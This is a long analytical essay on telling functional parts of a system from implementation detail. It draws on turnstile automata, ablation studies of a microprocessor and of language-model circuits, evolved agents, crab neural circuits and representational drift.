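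|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | dark |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | lit |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | dark |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | lit |

In ordinary binary, the lamp follows the low wire, and the high wire has no effect on it. In Gray code, only one wire changes at each pulse, and the lamp must light when the two wires differ. The high wire takes the low wire's old value, and the low wire takes the opposite of the high wire's old value.

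*Ablation* means removing or freezing a part to see whether behaviour changes. In the ordinary binary machine, we can freeze the high wire at either value and the lamp works as before. In the Gray-code machine, the lamp stays lit from the next pulse on if we freeze the high wire, and stays dark if we freeze the low wire. This machine still has four states where two would do, since partition refinement merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, as in the binary machine. An investigator who removed one wire at a time would miss this redundancy because each removal changes the lamp's behaviour.

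A machine can also have surplus parts without surplus states. Suppose we give the two-state turnstile a second digit that flips along with the first but has no connection to the lamp. The digits always read 00 or 11, so the machine still has only two reachable states, and both are functional. Yet removing the second digit would not change how the lamp behaves. The Gray-code machine has surplus states but no surplus parts, so an engineer would have to rewire it, rather than just remove parts, to get its minimal equivalent.

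### Necessary, sufficient and minimal sets

A set of parts is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing the set changes the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives the removal of everything else. It is *minimal* if it is sufficient and contains no smaller sufficient set.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* to show that researchers often settle for less than this. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are at 1, and its output always equals x₂.

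| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | always 0 |

Suppose a researcher removes parts one at a time and restores any part whose removal spoils the output. Removing v₆ does not spoil the output, so it stays out. After that, removing any single part spoils the output. This is because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅, so removing one member of a pair leaves the other uncancelled. The search stops with five parts, although v₁ alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues call such a set *locally minimal*. Their stricter standard, *subset-minimal*, corresponds to the definition above and requires testing removals in combination.

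Even that doesn't give a single answer. The pair v₂ and v₄ is also subset-minimal, since combining x₁ with "x₁ and x₂ differ" recovers x₂, and this pair doesn't include v₁. The smallest set is v₁ alone, but all six parts feed the output in the actual network, so there is no basis for treating v₁ as the real source of the answer and the other parts as irrelevant.

### Backups and INUS conditions

Either of a person's two kidneys can keep the concentration of the blood steady on its own. A surgeon who removed either kidney and saw no change might wrongly conclude that it had been doing nothing. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, report this example from work by the philosopher Carl Craver and colleagues. The same mistake is possible with the three copies of the digit in the majority-vote turnstile, and with the *degeneracy* of animal circuits,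 in which structurally different parts or settings produce the same behaviour.

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a definition that covers such cases. His example was a house fire that investigators say was caused by a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't sufficient, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. It wasn't necessary, since a dropped cigarette could have started a fire. But it was a necessary part of one set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie called this an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

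Each kidney is an INUS condition of steady blood concentration, and v₂ is an INUS condition of the toy network's output. The idle high wire and v₆ are not, because no minimal sufficient set contains them. The definition separates redundant parts from idle ones, which removing one part at a time cannot do. But it doesn't identify which parts are working now. A spare wheel in the boot meets the definition because the car could run on the spare and three of its other wheels, even while it is running on the four already fitted.

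Finding INUS conditions also takes many experiments, since twenty parts have more than a million subsets. Each removal can also do more than the experimenter intended. In the Gray-code machine, the high wire's apparent role depends on where we cut it. When we froze the wire, the lamp stuck because the low wire takes its next value from the high one. If we freeze only its signal to the lamp and let the counter run, the lamp is right in states 0 and 1 and wrong in states 2 and 3.

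### Changing the whole and changing the part

A removal test changes a part to see what happens to the whole. Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* points out that neuroscientists also work in the opposite direction, by giving an animal a task and recording which parts become active. On Craver's *mutual manipulability* account, a part is relevant to what the whole does if we can change the whole's behaviour by changing the part, and change the part by changing the whole's behaviour. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, illustrate this with the mimosa, a plant that folds up when touched. To show that the release of potassium in certain cells is part of how it folds, an experimenter could block the potassium channels and see whether the plant still folds, then touch the plant and see whether the cells release potassium.

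Testing in both directions is an improvement. Blood flow in the brain increases while someone performs a mental task, but Craver argues that it isn't part of the mechanism, because preventing the increase would not prevent the performance. Likewise, people passing through the turnstile change the idle high wire, but changing the wire doesn't affect the lamp. The fuse in the lamp's supply fails in the other direction, since blowing it puts the lamp out but no ordinary run of visitors affects it. That is a better reason to exclude the fuse than any that removal gives, though it no longer holds if power surges count as inputs. Both wires in the Gray-code machine pass the test in both directions.

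The main objection concerns the intervention on the whole. Craver relies on James Woodward's theory of causation, under which an ideal intervention affects anything else of interest only through the variable it targets. But a whole can't behave differently unless some of its parts do. Whatever makes the mimosa fold also changes its cells, and not through the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that, on Woodward's original theory, either no part is ever relevant in Craver's sense or this kind of relevance is a form of causation, which most defenders of the account deny.

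Craver and colleagues revised the account in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). As Baumgartner and Casini describe it, the new version treats the behaviour as a link between an input and an output, and counts a part as relevant if it lies causally between them. Three results together are enough to establish this, provided the part's activity is of a similar kind and size in each experiment:

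- Blocking the part while supplying the input alters the output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- Supplying the input and getting the output comes with activity in the part.

The test no longer requires intervening on the whole. But a kidney fails the blocking experiment and is still relevant, so a part can be relevant without producing all three results. Baumgartner and Casini object that the test therefore never shows that a part is irrelevant. This may not matter to someone who only wants to find the parts of a mechanism, but setting aside implementation details requires a test that can show irrelevance.

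### A microprocessor with one transistor stuck

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried removal on the MOS 6502, a processor whose organisation engineers already understand. The Apple I used this chip, and close variants ran the Commodore 64 and Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors in a simulation. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* in turn. They counted a game as disabled if the machine never drew its first picture.

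| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

None of these 186 transistors is specific to a game such as *Donkey Kong*. Transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders and registers, and every program uses those. Which games fail when a transistor is removed depends on which instructions happen to run before the first picture appears. Someone who interpreted these results the way neuroscientists often interpret brain damage could conclude that each of the 186 serves a particular game, a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

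The 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect are also hard to interpret, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and Jonas and Kording could test only whether they started up. Removing a transistor that the processor needs for keeping score might have no effect until much later. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. They found some that were strongly tuned to it, although they knew that none of the examples they showed was directly related to brightness.

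Much of the problem was the choice of behaviour and parts. Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would have been more informative if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. If it only added, the transistors whose removal spoiled the sum would include those in the adder. Single transistors were also too small a unit for the questions we usually ask about a computer. A register stores a number as a pattern of eight binary digits, so no single transistor represents 37.

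### Circuits in language models

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models call a set of parts that produces some behaviour a *circuit*. Much of their vocabulary for testing circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied the small version of GPT-2. In its task, which Sutter and colleagues later used, one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name.

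The parts in this study are *attention heads*, which move information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26. Some of these heads detect the name that occurs twice (the giver's), others steer attention away from it, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

The test of the circuit measures the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. This average is F(M) for the whole model M and F(C) for the circuit C running without the other heads. C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

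| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | F(C) was 87% of F(M) |
| Completeness | For every set K in the circuit, F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) | Close for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search found gaps of up to 87% of F(M) |
| Minimality | For every head v in the circuit, there is a set K such that removing v after K makes a large difference | At least 1% of F(M) for every head |

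Completeness is on the list because some heads can back up others. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Of the eight "backup name movers" they identified, four had already behaved much like name movers, but one of the others had been paying more attention to the wrong name and copying that. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness. Checking completeness fully would mean testing every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in all. The subsets that exposed the largest gaps usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

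"Minimality" in this list is quite different from minimality in automata theory. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. The two together count as minimal, because every part of one circuit matters once the other is removed. The smallest equivalent system would need only one. The criterion is closer to Mackie's, because it keeps redundant parts and drops idle ones. That suits an inventory of what the model contains, but a circuit that meets the criterion may be much larger than the task requires.

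Wang and colleagues also had to choose a replacement for a removed head's output. Zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead used the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name should come next but not which one.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show that a poor choice of replacement can make a removal test uninformative. They study how language models pick up invented labels from examples in a prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. At the position where the model has to answer, they kept the heads in their circuit and replaced the output of all the others. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the model failed. It failed about equally badly when they kept a random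 set of heads or none, so they could learn nothing about the circuit from this test. They then took the replacements from closely matched prompts. On one type of label, the right answer normally leads by 0.55 nats (a logarithmic measure of how much more probable it is). Keeping only the circuit reduced that lead by 0.28 nats, while keeping a random set of about the same size reduced it by 0.65, more than the entire lead.

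### Several explanations that all pass

More than one explanation of the same network can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then worked out which logic gates the units in each circuit could stand for, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also took two algorithms for XOR and used the interventions of causal abstraction to look for each one in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

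A unit that adds two binary inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. The unit's values fit both descriptions, so to choose between them we have to find out whether later units respond to the difference between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, or both.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* if they cover the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of these explanations seem less opposed than the word suggests. A network can contain two sets of units that are each enough to produce the behaviour, as a body contains two kidneys, so both explanations can be true if they describe only what each set can do. They conflict if each is meant to describe how the network normally produces the behaviour.

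Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out, because several were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, though only up to about four gates. Networks trained on more tasks may therefore have fewer alternative readings, but the networks tested were tiny.

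Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for the same problem in a real language model, GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), they searched for circuits that perform the task with two names, and penalised each search for reusing connections from circuits already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, get every sentence right when all other connections are set to zero, but share only 96 connections. After twenty searches, only 11 connections were in every circuit.

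Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backups, which matter only after damage, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. When they removed the smaller circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names. Yet the model still had all but 96 connections of the larger circuit, which has perfect accuracy on its own. Evidently, a set of parts can be sufficient when the rest of the network is disabled but fail when the rest is running.

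Their smallest circuit is a chain of three connections that runs through a single attention head, number 7 in layer 10, and gets 86.7% of sentences right. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a *negative* name mover, because in the intact model it lowers the scores of the names it attends to and reduces the right name's lead. The head may succeed on its own because the wrong name occurs twice, so its score is lowered more. If so, the smallest circuit solves the task in a way that the whole model does not, and the lookup table problem also arises for parts of a system.

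Removing any one of the three connections from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The connections must therefore do more in the full model than form a single chain to the answer, because cutting one link of such a chain would do as much harm as cutting two. An accuracy of 31% is also worse than guessing, so removing two connections pushed the model towards the wrong name as well as depriving it of information.

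### Parts that matter only together

In other cases, the work is spread across many parts. Gao and Gao removed 288 heads from a Llama model one at a time, and no removal changed the right label's lead by more than 0.12 nats. They then removed at once the 24 heads that seemed to suppress the right label, and its lead rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. An investigator who relied on single removals would have missed these heads.

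In a Qwen model, Gao and Gao found that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the lead, so a lead of 1.3 nats must come from at least seven heads, though they don't report a minimal set. They also removed 17 of the 20 heads that look up the matching label and multiplied the output of the remaining three by four. This made up for about half of the loss on one type of label and very little of it on another, so the removed heads must supply information that the remaining three lack.

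### When a part has content of its own

In the ordinary binary machine, the low wire probably represents whether the count is odd. Setting it to 1 lights the lamp, whatever the high wire is doing. In the Gray-code machine, setting the low wire to 1 lights the lamp when the high wire is at 0 and darkens it when the high wire is at 1. Each wire is at 1 in one odd state and one even state, so if the four states are equally common, neither wire alone carries information about whether the count is odd. The vehicle is the relation between the wires, which switches between differing and agreeing at every pulse, just as the minimal machine switches between its two conditions.

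A better test than removal is to vary one part while holding the others fixed, and to repeat this for each combination of values the others normally take. If varying the part sometimes changes the output, and always in the direction that the proposed content predicts, the part can have that content by itself. If the direction depends on the other parts, only a pattern that includes them can have that content. The test also gives the right result for the majority-vote turnstile, where flipping one copy of the digit changes the output only when the other two disagree, and never in the opposite direction. Each copy can therefore represent odd or even, although removing one may change nothing. Single removals are misleading in both cases because they make the Gray-code wires look like separate representations and the three copies look idle.

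Many parts of language models probably fall between representing something on their own and doing so only as part of a group. Each of Gao and Gao's label-matching heads tends to favour the label of the matching examples, so it makes sense to say that the head carries some evidence for "foo". But no single head determines the answer, and Gao and Gao describe the whole population by the direction in which it moves the network's activity. Similarly, one binary digit in the processor's register can represent whether 4 is among the powers of two that add up to the number, but only all eight digits together represent 37.

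We also need to restrict which patterns count as vehicles. If any pattern across a network could be one, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues would apply and every algorithm for the task would fit. "The wires differ" is acceptable because the lamp's own circuit compares the wires, so the machine uses the pattern. If only an investigator's software can extract a pattern, the investigator still has to show that the system uses it, by finding a later part of the system that responds to the pattern as a whole.

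## Evolved systems

The turnstile's builder could settle most disputes about its outputs and task. A crab's nervous system has no builder who could do the same, because natural selection produced it without a plan, by favouring ancestors that behaved well where they lived.

Selection acts on behaviour and on the use of resources such as energy. If two internal arrangements produce the same behaviour and use the same resources, selection cannot favour either. Suppose turnstiles had offspring in proportion to how often their lamps were right. The four-state and two-state machines would reproduce equally well, and the extra two states could persist for as long as they used no extra resources. Selection can also preserve physical accidents. If heat leaking from one part happened to make another part work better, the leak would spread. An evolved system may therefore have many features that do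 nothing, and it may depend on others that look irrelevant.

### Agents that evolved a memory

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, evolved simulated agents and measured how much their internal states registered about their surroundings. An agent moves left or right along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges connect. A block falls diagonally for 20 steps, and the agent must catch it if it is two units wide and avoid it if it is four. The agent's four upward-facing sensors have a two-unit gap in the middle, and only three of their eight possible readings unambiguously show the block's size. To succeed, the agent must compare readings from at least two moments, so it needs memory.

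Each agent's controller had four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. Some controllers were artificial neural networks, in which a node's value depended on a weighted sum of other nodes. The others, which Marstaller and colleagues call Markov brains, used logic gates to connect the nodes. Mutations could change the wiring of both types. Each type had 200 runs of 10,000 generations, with 100 agents per generation. A stretch of an agent's genome had a 5% chance of being duplicated and a 2% chance of being deleted, so genomes tended to grow whether or not the additions were useful.

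The measure of representation is

R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M).

Here E is the state of the environment, S is the sensor readings, and M is the internal state, meaning the state of all the other nodes. H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment once we know the readings, and H(E|S,M) is the uncertainty once we also know the internal state. R is therefore the information about the environment that the internal state adds to the readings. Marstaller and colleagues reduced the environment to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor is active, which side the block is on, whether it is large, and which way it is moving.

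Fitness (the share of 80 starting positions that an agent handled correctly) and R rose over the generations in both types. Markov brains ended with higher values of both, and in 18 of the 200 runs they handled all 80 positions correctly, while the best neural network handled 77. The Markov brains' movements also became less predictable from the latest sensor readings, as expected if memory was guiding them.

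The link between R and fitness is weaker than these averages suggest. Across the 200 final Markov brains, fitter agents tended to have higher R (rank correlation 0.55), but across the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier experiment, neural networks with fixed wiring became fitter while R stayed roughly constant. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that neural networks form memories less easily than Markov brains. Part of the difference could also come from the measurement, because they rounded each internal node of the neural networks to 0 or 1 before calculating R, which can only remove information about the environment.

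### Information that nothing uses

R measures the information a system holds, whether or not the system uses it. At a random moment, the turnstile's count is equally likely to leave any remainder modulo 4. The turnstile's sensor detects only whether someone is passing now, which gives no information about the count. The table gives R for three machines with the same lamp behaviour, first with the remainder modulo 4 as the environment and then with only whether the count is odd or even.

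| Machine | R for the count modulo 4 | R for odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Four-state counter | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Two-state counter | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two-state counter with an unread paper tape | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The four-state counter stores 2 bits and uses 1. By the measure in the first column, it represents twice as much as the two-state counter, and so does a machine with a tape that nobody reads. The second column gives the right answer, but only because we chose the environmental variable after learning what the lamp needs. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their four facts reflect what they thought was important.

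They use a digital camera as an example of what R is meant to exclude, since its internal state only copies what reaches the sensor. But if we take a photograph and then point the camera elsewhere, the stored picture carries information about a scene no longer on the sensor, so R is above zero even though the camera does nothing with the picture.

It would be better to merge the surplus states first and then calculate R for what is left. All three turnstiles would then score 1 bit in both columns. This would be feasible for a Markov brain, whose 12 non-sensor nodes have only 4,096 possible combinations of values. Marstaller and colleagues instead tried to simplify the logic of one perfect Markov brain. They note that finding the smallest set of logical rules is probably intractable, and that evolution can produce designs nobody fully understands. The minimal machine would be much easier to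 find than the smallest set of rules, but it would not show which nodes do the representational work.

### One rhythm from many settings

Real nervous systems add a complication because they differ between animals of the same species. In crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives stomach muscles. One of its circuits produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three kinds of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in turn. In lobsters, a cycle takes about a second and a half.

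Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned by simulating a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses (the connections between neurons). They tried every combination of five or six strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each neuron.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
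| Fifteen features of the rhythm within the range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

Every combination of neuron versions appeared among the 452,516 circuits in the last row. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from no connection to one that almost fixed the receiving cell's voltage. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show that real circuits vary this much. By itself, such a database shows only that the variation would be harmless. But Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reported two- to sixfold differences between animals in many of the quantities that matter to the circuit.

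By the definition used so far, most of the settings are implementation detail, because each could be different while the rhythm stays the same. But almost 98% of the combinations failed. A synapse can have nearly any strength if the other settings suit it, while changing it alone in a particular animal might stop the rhythm. A setting can therefore be an implementation detail of the species' behaviour and still be indispensable in one individual. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, compares two of the model circuits that have the same rhythm. A drug that blocks one potassium current might weaken the first and leave the second unaffected. An experimenter who averaged the two results would find a moderate effect that neither circuit shows.

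Other experiments have exposed differences that the normal rhythm hides. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, warmed the part of the crab's circuit that sets the pace, after isolating it from the rest. These crabs live through daily swings between about 8 and 24°C, and at moderate temperatures the isolated cells kept the same pace as an intact circuit. Above 23°C, some preparations sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, in two distinct ways. Intact circuits also respond alike at ordinary temperatures and fail differently at extreme ones, according to Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*

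Disturbances other than heat can also reveal such differences. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, studied 141 crab preparations that had lost the nerve input carrying chemical signals from elsewhere in the nervous system. On average, the probability of a regular rhythm fell by about 31 percentage points, but the response varied strikingly among preparations. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, simulated 100 circuits with similar rhythms and altered their settings at random. The circuits differed in how much change they could tolerate, but all withstood changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*,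 modeled a single neuron and found that settings that produced the same firing pattern at one level of potassium in the surrounding fluid could produce different patterns at another.

Whether these hidden differences are functional therefore depends on which conditions we include. For an evolved system, the conditions its ancestors lived in are a reasonable choice. Crabs' ancestors must often have been in water at 20°C but probably seldom or never at 31°C, so most of the differences that appear only at 31°C are surplus under ancestral conditions.

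A setting can pass the test without being a representation, and most of these settings resemble the turnstile's gear ratio. Acclimation is a harder case. After the unusually warm winter of 2011–12, Marder and colleagues found that crabs from warmer water than usual kept their rhythm at temperatures up to about 36°C. Something in those circuits carried information about recent temperatures and helped the animals tolerate heat, and that information could have become out of date if the sea had suddenly cooled. This comes close to meeting all of Harding's conditions. Ramsey could answer that the warmer water had merely retuned the circuits, because no later stage uses the change as a record of the temperature.

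### A circuit that depended on its own silicon

Studies of the pyloric circuit start from a good list of variables, but in 1996 Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, reported an evolved system for which the obvious list was wrong. Thompson used a chip whose cells can be set to perform different logical operations and connected in different ways. A computer program evolved the settings for a 10-by-10 block of cells, testing each candidate on the chip itself. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

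This is hard because the chip had no clock and each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle. But after several thousand generations, the circuit did the task almost perfectly.

Thompson then looked for the working part of the circuit by fixing cells at constant values. Fixing most of them made no difference. But a few cells affected performance even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggested they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also did worse when Thompson moved the same settings to another part of the chip, and it worked only within a temperature range of about 10°C.

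An engineer who described the chip as a network of logic gates would have deleted the disconnected cells as surplus, and the circuit would have failed. The minimisation would have been correct for the logic diagram, but the diagram was not an adequate description of the chip. In Ashby's terms, it left out variables that helped determine what happened next, such as tiny delays and voltages between the two logical levels. Thompson found the omission by intervening on the hardware, so it is worth testing physical parts even when a wiring diagram seems to make the test unnecessary.

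None of this shows that the disconnected cells represented the tones. Holding a cell at a fixed value can disrupt a circuit just by changing the timing of neighbouring cells, so an experimenter would still have to test whether the disconnected cells meet Harding's conditions.

### When the code changes and the behaviour doesn't

Even a correct list of variables may identify a vehicle only temporarily. In many parts of the brain, neurons gradually change what they respond to over days or weeks, while the animal performs a familiar task just as well. Neuroscientists call this *representational drift*.

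*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies. They recorded more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of the cortex while six mice walked around a figure-8 maze, in 13 or 14 sessions over 47 days. For each place in the maze, they compared patterns of activity between sessions. The correlation averaged 0.47 for neighbouring sessions and 0.12 for the sessions furthest apart. It decayed at a similar rate in all four regions, and Peters and colleagues found no sign of a permanent stable part.

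Some apparent drift may come from changes in behaviour that experimenters overlook. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, showed 14 people the same pictures in six sessions over a few weeks. The participants gradually shifted which parts of the pictures they looked at. Yuan and colleagues then darkened the parts that had received less attention and gave the pictures to an artificial vision network. The network's activity drifted from session to session, although the network itself had not changed.

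This shows that shifting attention can produce something like drift, but not that it explains all drift. Peters and colleagues still found drift after allowing for the mice's position, speed, acceleration and the force they applied to the apparatus, though this list does not include where the mice were looking. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) used virtual reality to control more tightly what mice saw, and found that differences in the environment or in behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Neuroscientists still disagree about drift. The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain* describes a meeting where about 100 of them voted on claims about it and agreed on little. Drift isn't universal either. McGill University's *Brandon lab new findings suggest that neural representations in our memory system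 are more stable than previously thought* mentions extremely stable codes in several species.

If the drift is real, a vehicle cannot simply be a fixed set of neurons firing at fixed rates. Peters and colleagues suggest that the distances between the activity patterns for different places might stay the same. The changes they saw were consistent with an *orthogonal transformation*, a rotation or reflection of the whole pattern of activity that preserves those distances. In the simplest case, one neuron fires at the left-hand reward and another at the right-hand reward, and a month later they have swapped roles. Each neuron's tuning has changed completely, but the two patterns are as far apart as before.

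This arrangement of distances can't be the whole vehicle, because it is the same before and after the exchange. A later stage that still treated the first neuron's firing as "left" would send the mouse the wrong way. For behaviour to stay the same, the later stages must change along with the neurons, or something must correct the signal before it reaches them.

The turnstile can drift in the same way. If an engineer swaps the roles of the two positions in its two-state counter every night and rewires the lamp to match, position 0 means "even" on Monday and "odd" on Tuesday, but the minimal equivalent never changes. The difference between the positions is functional on any given day, but which position has which role is an implementation detail over the week. Drift is less of a problem for the minimality proposal than for the idea that particular cells have lasting contents, because the proposal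 identifies a state by what follows from it, and that can stay the same while the cells change.

It does require a new translation from neurons to states each day, and the translation needs its own evidence. On the last day, researchers could test it by recreating the first day's pattern for the left-hand reward. If the later stages had kept up with the drift, the mouse should not act as if it were there. Researchers can find the "same" vehicle again more easily if they describe vehicles more coarsely, for example by the percentage of neurons active in a region. But Mace points out in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that such a description cannot rule out other candidates.

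### Function from history or from present use

Evolution offers a possible substitute for the builder's intentions. On a *selected-effect* account, a part's function is whatever its ancestors did that caused selection to favour them. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped earlier animals survive. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea from the 1980s onwards and also used it to explain content. Hacohen (2024) lists Millikan among those who try to account for content without relying on anyone's intentions or conventions.

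A history of selection does not always settle what a state is about. Neander and Millikan can accept the same facts about the frog's ancestors and still disagree about what the frog's state represents. Neander emphasised what a perceptual system was selected to respond to, which favours "small dark moving thing". Millikan emphasised what had to be true for the mechanisms that use the state to succeed, which favours "food".

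The main alternative is the *causal-role* account that Robert Cummins proposed in 1975. It defines a part's function as its contribution to some present ability of the whole system. On this account, the last digit of the turnstile has the function of tracking odd and even because that is how the machine controls its lamp, whatever the machine's origin. The minimality test is close to this view, since it also ignores history.

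The two accounts differ on structures that no longer have any effect. Suppose the ancestors of an island bird had a brain cell that fired when a hawk flew overhead and made the bird crouch. There are no hawks on the island, and after many generations the cell's connection to the crouching circuit has disappeared. The cell still fires if an experimenter shows the bird a hawk-shaped silhouette, but the firing has no further effect, so the minimality test counts it as a surplus difference. A selected-effect account that counts selection in the distant past still gives the cell the function of signalling hawks. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 version counts only recent selection, so the cell loses its function once selection has stopped maintaining it.

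Godfrey-Smith's version gives the better answer for the island bird, but the older history seems relevant to a different case, in which a single bird is born without the connection on the mainland, where hawks are common. We would naturally call its cell a hawk detector that doesn't work, just as a heart that cannot pump is still a heart. The minimality test correctly implies that neither bird's cell signals the presence of hawks to the rest of the brain, but it cannot distinguish a part that has lost its function from one that is failing to perform it. To say that something has gone wrong in the mainland bird, we need its history, or at least a comparison with other birds.

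A duplicate with no history raises the opposite problem. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact physical copy of a person. If the lightning assembled a copy of a frog instead, the copy would catch flies as well as the original, and its nervous system would have the same minimal equivalent and the same causal roles. But it would have no ancestors, so on a selected-effect account none of its parts would have a function and none of its states would have content, and it would not be making a mistake if it snapped at a pellet.

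Millikan and Neander accepted this result, replying that a theory of function should explain actual organisms and need not agree with our intuitions about impossible accidents. That is a fair reply about frogs, but the simulated agents make the case less fanciful. Before starting evolution, Marstaller and colleagues generated 100,000 random controllers of each type, a few of which performed unusually well. A random controller could, however improbably, be identical, node for node, to one that took 10,000 generations to evolve. The two would catch the same blocks, have the same R and fail in the same way when an experimenter held a node's value constant. It would be odd to say that only the evolved one keeps track of which way the block is moving.

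Functional structure seems to depend on present organisation. It is less clear that content does, because a state with content must be able to be wrong, and the random controller has no past successes to set a standard. Shea's account offers a compromise, since task functions can come from learning as well as natural selection. The swamp frog would start without content but could acquire it as its own successes began to shape its behaviour. The random controller doesn't learn, so its only standard of error is the one the experimenters set when they decided it should catch small blocks.

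## Trained neural networks

Training, like natural selection, mostly selects systems by their outputs, so their internals can vary widely. The simplest example is a network with one input x, one hidden value and one output. The hidden value is w₁x, where w₁ is the first weight, and the output is y = w₂w₁x, where w₂ is the second. The output is 6x both when w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2 and when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 6, but the hidden value is 3x in the first case and x in the second.

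Larger networks allow many more changes of this kind. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes several for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0.

| Change that leaves the outputs the same | What someone recording the hidden layer would see |
|---|---|
| Swap two units in a layer, along with their connections | The same values in different places |
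| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 | A unit that seems ten times as active |
| Add a unit whose outgoing weights are all 0 | An active unit that has no effect |
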